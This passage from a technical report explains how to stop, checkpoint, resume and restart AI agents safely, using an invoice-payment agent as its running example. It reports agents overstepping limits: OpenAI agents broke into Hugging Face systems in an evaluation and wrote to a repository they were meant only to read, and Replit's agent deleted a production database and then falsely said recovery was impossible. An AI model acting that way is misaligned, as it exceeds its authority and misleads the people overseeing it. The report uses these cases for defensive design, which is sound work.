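5. **Seal the record.** The harness closes the log in a way that makes later changes detectable. By this point the log also covers the shutdown.
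6. **Tell a person.** The message explains why the agent stopped, where the saved state is and which payments are in doubt.
7. **Stay stopped.** Nothing restarts the job until someone with the authority to do so allows it.

The second step comes before the third because the bank's reply may take a while, and a faulty agent could start something else in the meantime. The gateway should still let an order it has already accepted finish, because withdrawing permission halfway through might create the doubt that the third step is meant to remove.

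Because the message is the sixth step, nobody will be alerted if the harness gets stuck while saving state. The harness can avoid this by sending a one-line alert as soon as the trigger fires and the full report later. If someone is trapped under a vehicle, that first alert is urgent and saving state can wait.

### An orderly stop with a deadline

A stop that waits politely for every step could wait forever. The usual solution is to ask the program to stop, give it a fixed time, and then kill it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, works this way. It runs programs in containers, which are packages that isolate a program from others on the same machine, and groups containers into units called pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, deleting a pod has the following effects:

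1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and starts a countdown, the grace period, which is 30 seconds by default.
2. If the pod's owner has defined a clean-up command, Kubernetes runs it. The time it takes counts towards the grace period.
3. Kubernetes sends a TERM signal to the main process in each container. A program can catch this signal and shut itself down.
4. If anything is still running when the countdown ends, Kubernetes sends a KILL signal, which ends it without any chance to clean up.

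Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* notes that Kubernetes moves on at once if the program exits early, and advises a longer grace period for programs that usually need more than 30 seconds. A generous limit therefore costs nothing when the shutdown goes well. For the invoice harness, the limit should satisfy

*t*(clean-up command) + *t*(bank's reply) + *t*(save and seal) < grace period

If the bank can take 45 seconds to reply and the harness then needs ten seconds to save and seal, an orderly stop can take 55 seconds. Kubernetes allows 30 seconds by default, so it could kill the harness while the harness is waiting for the bank, and the stop would end the same way as the crash at number 212. A limit of 70 seconds leaves some margin. A much longer limit would give a faulty harness more time to do damage, which is another reason to withdraw its access to the bank first.

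Kubernetes can also keep helper containers, known as sidecars, running until the main containers have exited, so a logging program run as a sidecar can record the whole shutdown. If the main containers use up the grace period, however, the sidecars get only a short time to finish.

An operator can force Kubernetes to delete a pod immediately. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended, with a warning that the program may keep running indefinitely. A replacement with the same name can start straight away, so two agents could be paying the same invoices.

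### Work that outlives the agent

Agent frameworks have built-in controls that pause a run for approval, cancel it or end it after a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that these controls all rely on the assumption that no restricted action takes place while the run is paused or after it has ended. It reports that this assumption failed in several independently designed frameworks.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test in which developers interrupted their own harness during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect, and the harness then exited with the code that normally means success. The remedy is to end the running tool's whole process group, which loses any partial work.

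Ending a process group doesn't stop work that runs elsewhere. By the time somebody stops the invoice agent, it might have asked a second agent to email suppliers about missing details and scheduled a retry of failed payments for 5 am. Both tasks could still run after the main process ends. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends recording everything each agent starts or delegates, and the permissions involved, in a log the agents cannot change. The shutdown program uses this log to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It then checks for anything that is still running or could start again.

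Revoking access is the most dependable of these measures, because it also works on tasks that are missing from the record. If the second agent and the 5 am retry can reach the bank only through a permission derived from the main agent's, withdrawing the main agent's permission stops payments by all three. The shutdown also has to withdraw the separate permission for sending emails. If the record is incomplete and the permissions are shared with other jobs, the company may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping the agent.

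Shared storage is easy to overlook, but a shutdown has to clear or lock it before any new agent can read it, because messages and instructions left there can outlast the agents that wrote them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. *The Law of Stop* notes that they communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify.

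The software that runs the agent may also restart it. Kubernetes can automatically restart a container that exits, first after ten seconds and then, if it keeps failing, after delays of up to five minutes. This helps after a memory leak. But if somebody has stopped the invoice agent for paying the wrong supplier, the restart setting has to be off before the process ends, or the agent could be running again before anyone has checked the payments.

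## What state must be saved, and how often?

Saving state is the fourth step of an orderly shutdown. A crash skips the shutdown, so a system that must survive crashes has to save checkpoints while it runs.

### What a restart needs

A machine needs to save fairly little: for the warehouse cart, its position, its mode and any active faults. The active faults are the most dangerous to lose. If a dead sensor had limited the cart to walking pace and a restart clears that fault, the cart will set off at full speed with the sensor still dead. The saved position is only a starting guess, because somebody may have pushed the cart aside while it was off. The cart should measure its position again before it moves.

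An agent needs much more. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, include task ledgers, permissions, credentials, open commitments and external effects as well as what people usually call memory. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

| State | In the invoice job | If a restart loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | The messages and tool results so far | The model has no idea what it was doing |
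| Plan | Pay invoices in pounds first, foreign ones later | The agent may skip a step |
| Memory | A note that one supplier bills in dollars | The agent repeats an old mistake |
| Files | The ledger and the downloaded invoices | Nobody can tell which invoices are finished |
| Running processes | A local program that converts currencies | Calls to that program fail |
| Permissions | A limit of £5,000 per payment | The agent has too much authority or too little |
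| Pending approvals | A £9,000 payment waiting for a manager | The payment never goes out, or goes out unapproved |
| External effects | The payments already made | The agent may pay them again |

### Saving only the conversation

The conversation is small and easy to save, so some agent tools save little else. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured what this loses. They sampled 100 tasks per benchmark that an agent could complete without a fault, and recorded each run. They then replayed the runs, crashed the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) once at a random point, and restored different amounts of state. The table shows how many tasks still ended correctly:

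| What they restored | Terminal-Bench, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench, iFlow | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, which often depend on programs running in the background. If only the conversation is restored after a restart, it may show that the model started a database server when none is running. SWE-bench consists of software repairs, which result in changes to files, so saving the files was enough.

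Unlike a replayed agent, a live one can react to missing state. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, using a live model instead of replay raised the success rate from 6% to 28% when only the conversation was saved, but lowered it from 48% to 34% when the files were saved too. Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that an agent that notices missing state may try to repair it and disturb the job further.

### What current systems save

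Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, compared five widely different ways of saving an agent's state:

| System | What it saves | When it saves | Copies it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, results and pending steps | After each step of the workflow | No limit by default |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | No limit unless the developer sets one |
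| Hermes | Project files | Before it changes files or runs commands it recognises as destructive | 20 per project by default |
| Cline | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | No limit by default |
| E2B | The whole sandbox, including running processes | When the developer requests it | All, until somebody deletes them |

In one experiment, researchers ran 347 tasks on each system and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the checkpoint had left out state that the rest of the task needed, and after the restore that state was in a different version. This never happened with E2B. A language model decided which state mattered, but a manual check found few mistakes in the results.

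To save a whole sandbox, E2B has to pause it, which adds more than four seconds, according to Wu, Chang and colleagues. When they saved files and processes after every turn (one exchange between the model and its tools) on a machine with 96 sandboxes, Claude Code's tasks took up to 3.78 times as long. Starting again from the beginning after a crash added less time, with tasks taking up to 1.67 times as long.

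Their own system, Crab, saves only what has changed. At the end of each turn, it checks whether the agent's commands left behind changed files, new or ended processes, or altered memory. Up to 87% of turns left nothing to save. Crab makes its copy while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and holds the reply back until the copy is complete. Saving files usually takes 20 to 100 milliseconds and saving processes 0.7 to 1 second, but most of this overlaps with the wait for the model. Even with one crash per task, tasks took at most 1.9% longer than without crashes or checkpoints. In 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand, Crab missed no change that it should have saved.

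These tests used tasks whose effects stay inside the sandbox. A short program that sends a payment over the network might change no file and leave no process behind. Crab would then detect nothing to save in the sandbox, although its conversation log would still contain the exchange.

### Write-ahead logging

A checkpoint made before invoice 212 contains no trace of that payment, and the harness crashed before it could make another. Databases deal with this problem by write-ahead logging, in which a program records what it is about to do before doing it. For a payment, the harness takes three steps:

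1. **Record the intention.** It writes the invoice number, amount, account and a unique reference to the ledger. It then waits until the disk confirms the write, because an operating system may hold new data in memory for a while and a power cut would erase it.
2. **Act.** It sends the order to the bank with the same reference.
3. **Record the result.** It adds the bank's reply to the ledger.

If the harness crashes after sending order 212, the ledger contains 211 intentions with results, one intention without a result, and nothing for the other 288 invoices. Those 288 are safe to pay, because the harness always records an order before sending it. Only order 212 is in doubt, and staff can search for its reference at the bank. The ledger helps only modestly when the harness pays one invoice at a time, since staff would already know to check 212. If the harness sends ten orders at once, the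 ledger shows which of them are in doubt.

A database can use its log to finish or undo an interrupted change because it controls both the log and the data. The harness doesn't control the bank, so it needs to log the intention and the result of each action separately. Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Saving progress only after acting led to errors in 90 cases, because the restored agent could repeat an action. Recording the action as complete beforehand led to errors in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened. With separate entries, the harness can tell when an action's outcome is unknown and check with the bank before doing anything else. Safe resumption also involves making repeated orders harmless.

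Crab also records some commands before they run. If the agent works from outside the sandbox and the sandbox crashes during a command, Crab restores the sandbox and issues the command again. Repeating the command is safe if all its effects were inside the sandbox, because restoring the checkpoint removes them. A payment order has effects outside the sandbox, so repeating it might pay the supplier twice.

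### Copies from different moments

A checkpoint can be wrong as a whole even if every part of it is correct. Suppose two agents share the night's budget of £10,000. Agent A has £6,000 left, agent B has £4,000, and A transfers £1,000 to B. If the harness saves A before the transfer and B after it, the saved balances are £6,000 and £5,000, so after a restore the agents could spend £1,000 more than the company allowed. If it saves A after the transfer but B before the money arrives, the saved balances total only £9,000.

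Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), found a way to take a consistent picture without stopping all the processes:

1. One process saves its own state, then sends a special message called a marker to every process it communicates with, before it sends them anything else.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends out markers in the same way.
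3. After saving its own state, each process also saves any ordinary messages that arrive from another process before that process's marker. These messages were in transit.

Suppose B starts the snapshot while A's £1,000 transfer is on its way. B saves £4,000 and sends a marker to A. A then saves its remaining £5,000 and sends its own marker. B receives the transfer before A's marker, so it saves the transfer as a message in transit. The total is £5,000 + £4,000 + £1,000 = £10,000. The snapshot can't count the money twice either, because if A saves its £6,000 before sending the transfer, A's marker reaches B before the money does and B saves £4,000.

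The saved state may not match the system at any single moment, but it is one the system could have passed through. The method requires all messages to arrive in the order they were sent, with none lost. It also requires every process to take part, but an outside system such as a bank won't pass on an agent's markers.

With a single agent, it is easier to pause everything briefly. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for current commands and remote calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes the sandbox. It then saves the files and processes and records how many remote calls the agent has made, before letting the agent continue. This added 1% to 3% to the time for system and database administration tasks. The count marks a position in the list of calls, and a restore would have to reverse any remote changes made after that point. The count correctly represents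 the state of the remote service only if nobody else changes the same data, which is rarely true of a company's bank account.

Two of the systems in the earlier comparison can restore files without restoring the matching history. Cline lets users restore files and task history separately, while Hermes restores the files but rewinds only the latest turn of the conversation. Wu, Li and colleagues found contradictory state in 489 of the 694 runs with these two systems, and in none with the other three. For example, an agent might read in its history that its repair passed all the tests when the restored files date from before the repair.

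### Crash-only design

A system that can always recover from a crash has less need for a separate clean shutdown. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposed programs that can stop only by crashing and start only by running their recovery procedure. Tilkov (2004) summarises the argument in a blog post of the same name: nobody can guarantee that a program will never crash, so it must be prepared for a crash anyway, and a second way of stopping adds unnecessary complexity.

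A crash-only program tests its recovery code every time it starts. In a conventional program, that code may go unused for months until a serious failure. A crash-only program would also lose nothing important if Kubernetes killed it at the end of the grace period.

Candea and Fox wrote about internet systems, where automatic retries can hide a crashed component from users. Retrying a web page request is harmless, but retrying a payment is not. So an orderly stop still helps the invoice agent, because waiting for the bank's reply leaves one fewer payment in doubt. But the harness should be able to restart correctly from its ledger without one.

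### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time away from the job, while rare ones mean repeating more work after a crash. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), gave a simple formula for the best compromise. Let *C* be the time needed to save, *M* the mean time between failures, and *T* the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the running time. A crash destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a share *T*/2*M*. The total overhead is roughly

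*C*/*T* + *T*/2*M*

and it is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*CM*)

If saving takes 30 seconds and the system fails every ten hours on average, the interval between saves is *T* = √(2 × 30 × 36,000) ≈ 1,470 seconds, or about 24.5 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then each take about 2% of the running time, so the total overhead is about 4%.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. Saving every 15 minutes would raise the overhead only to 4.6%, and saving every hour to 5.8%. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015) explains that Daly later added the restart time *R*, which makes the best interval √(2*C*(*M* + *R*)). With a restart time of ten minutes, that interval grows by only 12 seconds.

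Faster saving matters more. If a save takes one second, as Crab's slower saves do, the best interval is about 4.5 minutes and the overhead is less than 1%. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a way to save an agent's files and processes within milliseconds, which would make even shorter intervals practical.

The formula minimises lost computing time but leaves out external effects. If the invoice agent makes a payment every 20 seconds, it makes about 73 payments in each 24.5-minute interval. A crash halfway through the interval loses only about 12 minutes of computing, but the last checkpoint is missing about 37 payments, which a restarted agent might make again. Shortening the interval to 4.5 minutes would still leave up to 13 payments missing from the checkpoint.

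The agent must therefore save before each consequential action, however recent its last checkpoint is. For a payment, the short ledger entry from write-ahead logging is enough. If each write to disk takes 10 milliseconds, two entries for each of 500 payments add ten seconds to the night's run. The harness can take full checkpoints at the formula's interval and use the ledger to bring an older checkpoint up to date.

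### Damaged copies and stored secrets

A crash can also happen while the harness is writing a checkpoint. If the harness is overwriting its only earlier copy, the crash may leave no usable copy. Crab and Planarian keep the previous checkpoint valid until all parts of the new one are complete, and only then make the new one available for recovery.

A complete checkpoint can still contain bad data. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks and found that LangGraph silently saved state that broke the developer's own format rules. This happened in all five LangGraph releases tested, which spanned about a year. Only AutoGen AgentChat rejected altered state with an error. A format check wouldn't catch a wrong but well-formed number, so the invoice harness should also run its invariant checks before it saves.

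Some errors pass every check, and each new checkpoint then copies them. Young's formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the latest checkpoint is good. In Wu's personal assistant, failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. A harness that saves every 24.5 minutes and keeps 20 copies, the Hermes default, can go back only about eight hours. Keeping one copy per hour for a day and one per day for two months would take about 84 copies and reach back far enough for all of those failures.

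Each of those copies may also contain passwords and access keys. The documentation for Crabbox, a tool for running code on rented machines, warns that its full-disk checkpoints include credentials and logs, and advises users to delete those they no longer need. With one provider, Cloudflare, users can't delete the snapshots, which expire 30 days after they are created or last used, so the documentation tells users to replace any credential a snapshot may have captured.

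Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential may also keep working long after the user meant it to expire. The invoice harness can avoid both problems by leaving the bank credential with the payment gateway, outside the sandbox. The checkpoint then records only that the agent had permission to pay, and a restarted agent must request that permission from the gateway again.

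## Can a stopped system safely resume or undo its work?

After the crash, the harness's saved state shows whether the bank has paid each invoice except 212, so the harness needs a way to retry that payment order without paying twice.

### Three grounds for a safe retry

Repeating an action is safe if somebody can prove that the first attempt had no effect, if the action is idempotent, or if the receiver discards duplicates.

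The harness can search the bank's records for the reference on order 212. If the payment is there, no retry is needed. If it isn't, the order may still be on its way, so an empty search result a few seconds after the crash doesn't prove that a retry is safe. One remedy is to give each order an expiry time that the bank enforces. If order 212 expires at 2:15 am and the bank has no record of it at 2:20, it can no longer go through, and the harness can safely send a new one.

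An idempotent action has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times. Setting a supplier's phone number is idempotent, while adding £4,200 to a balance is not. Even an idempotent action can do harm if the agent repeats it late. If a colleague has corrected the phone number since the first attempt, the retry restores the old one. The harness can prevent this by adding a condition to the retry, such as changing the number only if nobody else has changed it.

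A bank transfer isn't naturally idempotent, so payment systems usually rely on the receiver to detect repeated orders. The sender attaches a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each order, and the bank stores the key with the result. If a second order arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and moves no money. The bank has to save the key and the payment in a single step, because a crash between the two would again leave it unclear whether the payment went through. It also has to keep the key for as long as the sender might retry. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, it will treat a Monday retry of Friday's payment as a new order.

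### Why language models break idempotency keys

The key protects the supplier and the company only if the retry uses the same key. An ordinary program can save the key and send it again, but a language model generates its request again after a restore and may include a different key.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The agent, Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, made up a reference for each transfer. It paid again under a new reference in all ten trials that restored it to a checkpoint just before the transfer, but never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. In their example, a payee who should receive $500 receives $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. Turning off the model's deliberate randomness doesn't solve the problem, because small rounding differences in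 the graphics processors can still change the model's output.

The test was small, and it let the model choose the reference. The harness can avoid this error by building the key from facts that a restore doesn't change, such as "invoice 212, payment 1", and writing it to the ledger before the order goes out. Any later order for the same invoice will then carry the same key, whatever the model writes.

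The rest of the order can still change. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regenerated request may differ from the original in both content and form. For example, the model might misread the invoice the second time and order a payment of £4,020 instead of £4,200. The bank should reject an order that reuses a key with a different amount, and the harness should then pass the invoice to a person.

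### Replaying a result or starting a new branch

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensured that each tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey lists at least 45 reported problems, including duplicate emails sent by CrewAI and repeated charges after retries in n8n, a workflow tool. It shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs, because it relies on bug reports, forum posts and documentation instead of tests, and popular frameworks attract more reports.

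Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, is a layer between the agent and its tools that records every irreversible call. After a restore, a small model compares each new call with the record. It ignores details that normally change, such as the reference and the time, and looks at those that show what the call is for, such as the recipient and the amount. One of two things then happens:

- If the new call has the same purpose as the old one, ACRFence replays the recorded result without running the call again.
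- If the purpose differs, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one and requires it to start an explicit new branch.

People restore checkpoints to continue a job after a crash, or to go back and try something different, such as another supplier. If the system always replayed the recorded result of a call, they couldn't try the alternative, but always running the call again would cause duplicates.

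Zheng and colleagues have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could make mistakes. If a supplier sends two invoices for £4,200 in the same week, the model might mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first. The second invoice would then go unpaid while the ledger showed a success. The invoice harness doesn't need a model for this comparison, because ordinary code can compare invoice numbers.

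### What five frameworks do when they resume

Khan, whose tests of damaged checkpoints came up earlier, proposed a "resume contract" that states what a framework should guarantee:

1. Work continues from the last saved state.
2. No external effect happens more than once on the same branch.
3. If somebody goes back and answers a question differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
4. The framework refuses to save malformed state.
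5. One approval allows one continuation.
6. Identical saved states lead to identical decisions about which tasks to skip and which to repeat.

A framework could satisfy all six rules by never resuming, so Khan adds that an interrupted run must eventually finish. A model checker, a program that checks every possible sequence of events in a simplified model, found no violation of the six rules in 7.4 million states. This shows that a system could satisfy all the rules together, but not that any real framework does. To test real frameworks, Khan ran simple programs on five of them, without a language model, and counted the external effects in a separate ledger.

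| Framework | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | It skipped completed tasks after a pause for approval but repeated them after a crash. It ignored a second, different answer to the same approval. |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It repeated completed steps, although its documentation says that restoring a checkpoint does not do this. |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | One method of waiting for a person repeated the start of a step, as the documentation warns. Another method repeated nothing. |
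| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | It could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Restoring the same state twice repeated no effects. |

CrewAI's repeated steps were especially hard to notice. In one test, the separate ledger showed that the first step had run twice, but CrewAI's saved counter still ended at the correct value because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from the beginning. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have been charged twice and CrewAI's own records would have looked correct.

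LangGraph followed the fifth rule when answers to an approval request arrived one after another, but not when they arrived together. When two processes answered the same request at once, both carried out the approved action in all ten trials. With 16 processes, the action happened 16 times. A duplicate can start for as long as the approved step is running, so a slow payment increases the risk. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before running anything. The first to claim it continues, and the others get an error.

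Khan also proves that some of these errors are unavoidable unless messages carry more information. For example, a manager's "yes" may arrive twice. The second message might be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or a request for a second branch. If the two messages are identical, no program can distinguish these cases, and any response will be wrong in one of them. Each message therefore needs a field that distinguishes a retry from a request for a new branch.

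The tests cover particular versions from July 2026 and don't show how often these faults occur in practice. Khan had not yet released the test code when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not easily repeat the measurements.

### Compensation and sagas

If the bank did pay invoice 212 twice, the company has to ask the supplier for a refund. This is a compensation, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can erase. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed organising long database jobs as sagas, in which each step has a compensation that the designers prepare in advance. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. With steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and compensations *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, a saga should end in one of two ways:

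*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ  or  *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

For an invoice of $5,000, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Reserve £4,000 of the budget | Release the £4,000 |
| Buy $5,000 | Sell the $5,000 |
| Pay the supplier | Ask for a refund |
| Email the supplier that the invoice is paid | Send a correction |

If the bank rejects the payment, the harness sells the dollars and then releases the budget. The bank may pay only £3,960 for the dollars, which would leave the company £40 worse off than if it had never started. The email comes last because the supplier may act on it before a correction arrives. In general, the steps that are hardest to offset should come as late as the job allows.

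If the payment times out, the harness has to find out what happened, in the same way as for order 212, before it starts compensating. Otherwise, the payment might still go through after the harness has sold the dollars needed for it.

A compensation can fail too. The supplier may refuse the refund, or the sale of the dollars may time out, leaving it unclear whether the sale went through. Each compensation therefore needs its own idempotency key and ledger entries. The risk of an incomplete rollback also grows with the number of compensations. If a rollback consists of ten independent compensations that each succeed 99% of the time, all ten succeed in 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of cases, and about one rollback in ten stops partway.

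The harness can retry a failed compensation if one of the three grounds applies. If a few attempts fail, it should stop, record which steps are still in effect and hand the case to a person. The agent shouldn't invent a substitute, such as deducting the money from the supplier's next invoice when it can't get a refund, because nobody has authorised that.

### When others have already used the result

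Undoing one part of a job can also invalidate later work that relied on it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. Its first subtask reads three people's calendars and proposes times, and its second picks a time and sends the invitations. The first subtask is later found to have used an out-of-date calendar. The software can easily restore and rerun that subtask, but the invitations have already been sent, and the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

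DART, their recovery system, allows a local restore only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system can identify exactly which subtask failed.
- The checkpoint belongs to that subtask and was complete when the system saved it.
- Repeating the work from the checkpoint affects no other subtask.
- No finished later work depends on output that the restore would discard.
- The restore doesn't cross an effect that the designers have marked as irreversible.

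DART picks the most recent checkpoint that passes. If none does, it blocks the local restore and reruns the whole task instead.

In tests where later work had to be preserved, the choice of checkpoint made a large difference. In a form-filling task, recovery failed when the only available checkpoint was from the start of the failed subtask. DART could use a later checkpoint that kept the submitted work. It repeated one action and reached the next milestone in about a second, whereas rerunning the whole task repeated 29 actions and took 35 seconds. In an audit of 47 recoveries across several kinds of task, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. The researchers judged none of the 35 unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. But 35 cases are too few to rule out a true rate of unsafe restores as high as about 8%, even if they were a random sample.

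DART requires designers to specify in advance where each subtask ends, what it reads and writes, and which effects are irreversible. It handles only failures that produce a visible signal, such as an error or a timeout. Its fallback is to run the whole task again, which the paper calls always safe, but if the task sends invitations or payments, a rerun would repeat them unless the receivers discard duplicates.

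### Rewinding an agent that is stuck

Restoring works best when an agent has damaged only its own files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent decide to go back when it is making no progress. The agent picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note.

On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The researchers also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one in both ways. The agents rescued 8% of them without rewinding and 30% with it. Leaving out parts of the system shows how they depend on one another:

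| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than not rewinding. Restoring only the conversation creates the same kind of mismatch as in Cline and Hermes. Without the note, the agent may repeat the mistake that made it rewind.

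The team built the 82 tasks around operations that are hard to reverse, which probably favours rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also received feedback on the first requirement they had failed, which many real jobs don't provide.

AgentRewind restores only the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace. If the invoice agent rewinds to a point before a payment, its conversation may mention that payment only in the note the agent wrote itself. The agent could leave a payment out of that note, so the harness has to keep the ledger outside the files and conversation it rewinds.

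Restoring a saved state also helps only if it predates the original error. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the visible symptom usually came much later, so the latest checkpoint would often already contain the error. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy the agent would have followed again. A language model, Claude, did the classification, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

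### The database that Replit's agent said was lost

A July 2025 incident shows why people shouldn't rely on an agent to say what is recoverable. Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a business-software community. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. It also reported that the agent said a rollback was impossible and claimed to have "destroyed all database versions".

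The claim that recovery was impossible was false. In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin first repeated it and then wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which may mean only that he started the rollback himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a 20 July post quoted by NDTV, he said that Replit had backups and could restore a project with one click, and he promised a refund and a postmortem.

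*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), an article from Replit's database supplier, had announced two months earlier that users could roll back both code and data. The Stack found the same statement in Replit's quick-start guide. According to SaaStr, however, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. SaaStr calls the false claim a lie, but without that documentation the agent could also have made up a plausible answer. In either case, Lemkin might have given up on data that he could still recover.

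After such a deletion, somebody should first cut off the agent's access, then check the provider's documentation or ask its support staff. They should also copy the current state before restoring anything, because a rollback discards every change made since the checkpoint, including good ones.

Replit then separated the databases used for development from those with live data, and gave the agent access to the documentation. According to Replit's current documentation, users can restore a live database to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. This doesn't restore the app's code, so the newer code may not work with the older data. If damage goes unnoticed for longer than the plan's limit, users also can't restore the database to a point before it happened.

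### Who may restart a stopped system

A safety stop should be latched, which means the system stays stopped until a person deliberately releases it. For example, an emergency stop button on a factory machine stays in after somebody presses it, and pulling it out only allows someone to start the machine with a separate command.

A stop needs a latch, which prevents automatic restart, when its cause may still be present. If the invoice agent paused because the exchange-rate service was down, it can continue by itself when the service returns. But if it stopped because it had paid the wrong supplier, the cause is probably still there, and the agent could repeat the mistake after an automatic restart. A stop with an unknown cause also needs a latch.

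The latch has to be stored where a restore can't change it. If the harness records "stopped" in its own files, restoring a checkpoint from before the stop will erase that record. The payment gateway is a better place, because it can refuse every order until somebody releases the latch there.

Sometimes nobody finds the cause, but suppliers still need to be paid. The company might then let the agent prepare payments while a person approves each one, or use the simple script that pays only exact matches. Either option limits the harm if the fault returns, and a second failure may provide better clues than the first.

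Neither the agent nor the scheduler that starts the nightly job should be able to release the agent's latch. An engineer can judge whether the fault is gone, but the finance department bears the risk of wrong payments, so both should probably have to agree to the release. Each release should allow only one restart. Otherwise two employees who respond to the same alert could start two agents, much as one approval led to 16 actions in Khan's test.

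Saved permissions also need a fresh check because they may be out of date. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for a second approval or pay the second supplier as well.

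They conclude that the software around the agent must decide what may happen next, using a record that the agent can't alter and that links each call to the action it refers to. Without that link, the software can't determine whether a restored request to approve "purchase 42" repeats the old request or makes a new one. A decision to allow a restore is valid only for the record at the time it was made, so the software must check again immediately before the restore takes effect. The support for this method is mainly mathematical proof, with a few tests.

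Before the invoice agent restarts, the gateway and the harness should check at least these permissions:

- Whether the agent may still pay at all, since someone may have withdrawn that permission after the stop.
- How much of the budget remains. If the checkpoint is 37 payments old, the saved figure is too high by the total of those payments.
- Whether the manager's approval of the £9,000 payment is still valid, and whether the agent has already used it.
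- Whether each supplier's account number is still current.

An agent restored from a saved state may still hold an approval but have no record of having used it. In two trials by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected them.

Suppose an employee now finds order 212 in the bank's records, and the harness adds the result to the ledger. An engineer fixes the memory leak, and the finance manager agrees to release the latch for one run. The gateway grants a new permission with the correct remaining budget. The agent starts at invoice 213, makes one payment, and continues with the other 287 only after the harness has found that payment in the bank's list.

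## What evidence must survive the failure?

The ledger and the bank's records were enough to establish what happened to invoice 212. If the agent had paid £4,200 into a stranger's account, investigators would also need to know what input the model had when it wrote the order and whether anyone had approved it, which a list of payments doesn't show.

Investigators use evidence to establish what happened, while the harness uses a checkpoint to continue the work. Once staff find payment 212 at the bank, the harness needs a ledger that includes the result, but an investigator needs the ledger as the crash left it, with the result missing. The harness can discard old checkpoints and repair damaged ones, but nobody can rely on repaired evidence. A correct final state can also hide a failure, as CrewAI's saved counter did in Khan's test. The harness should therefore add each correction to its log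 as a new entry and leave the old entries unchanged.

### The contents of an incident record

To investigate the payment to the stranger's account, somebody would need at least the following:

| Record | In the invoice job | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
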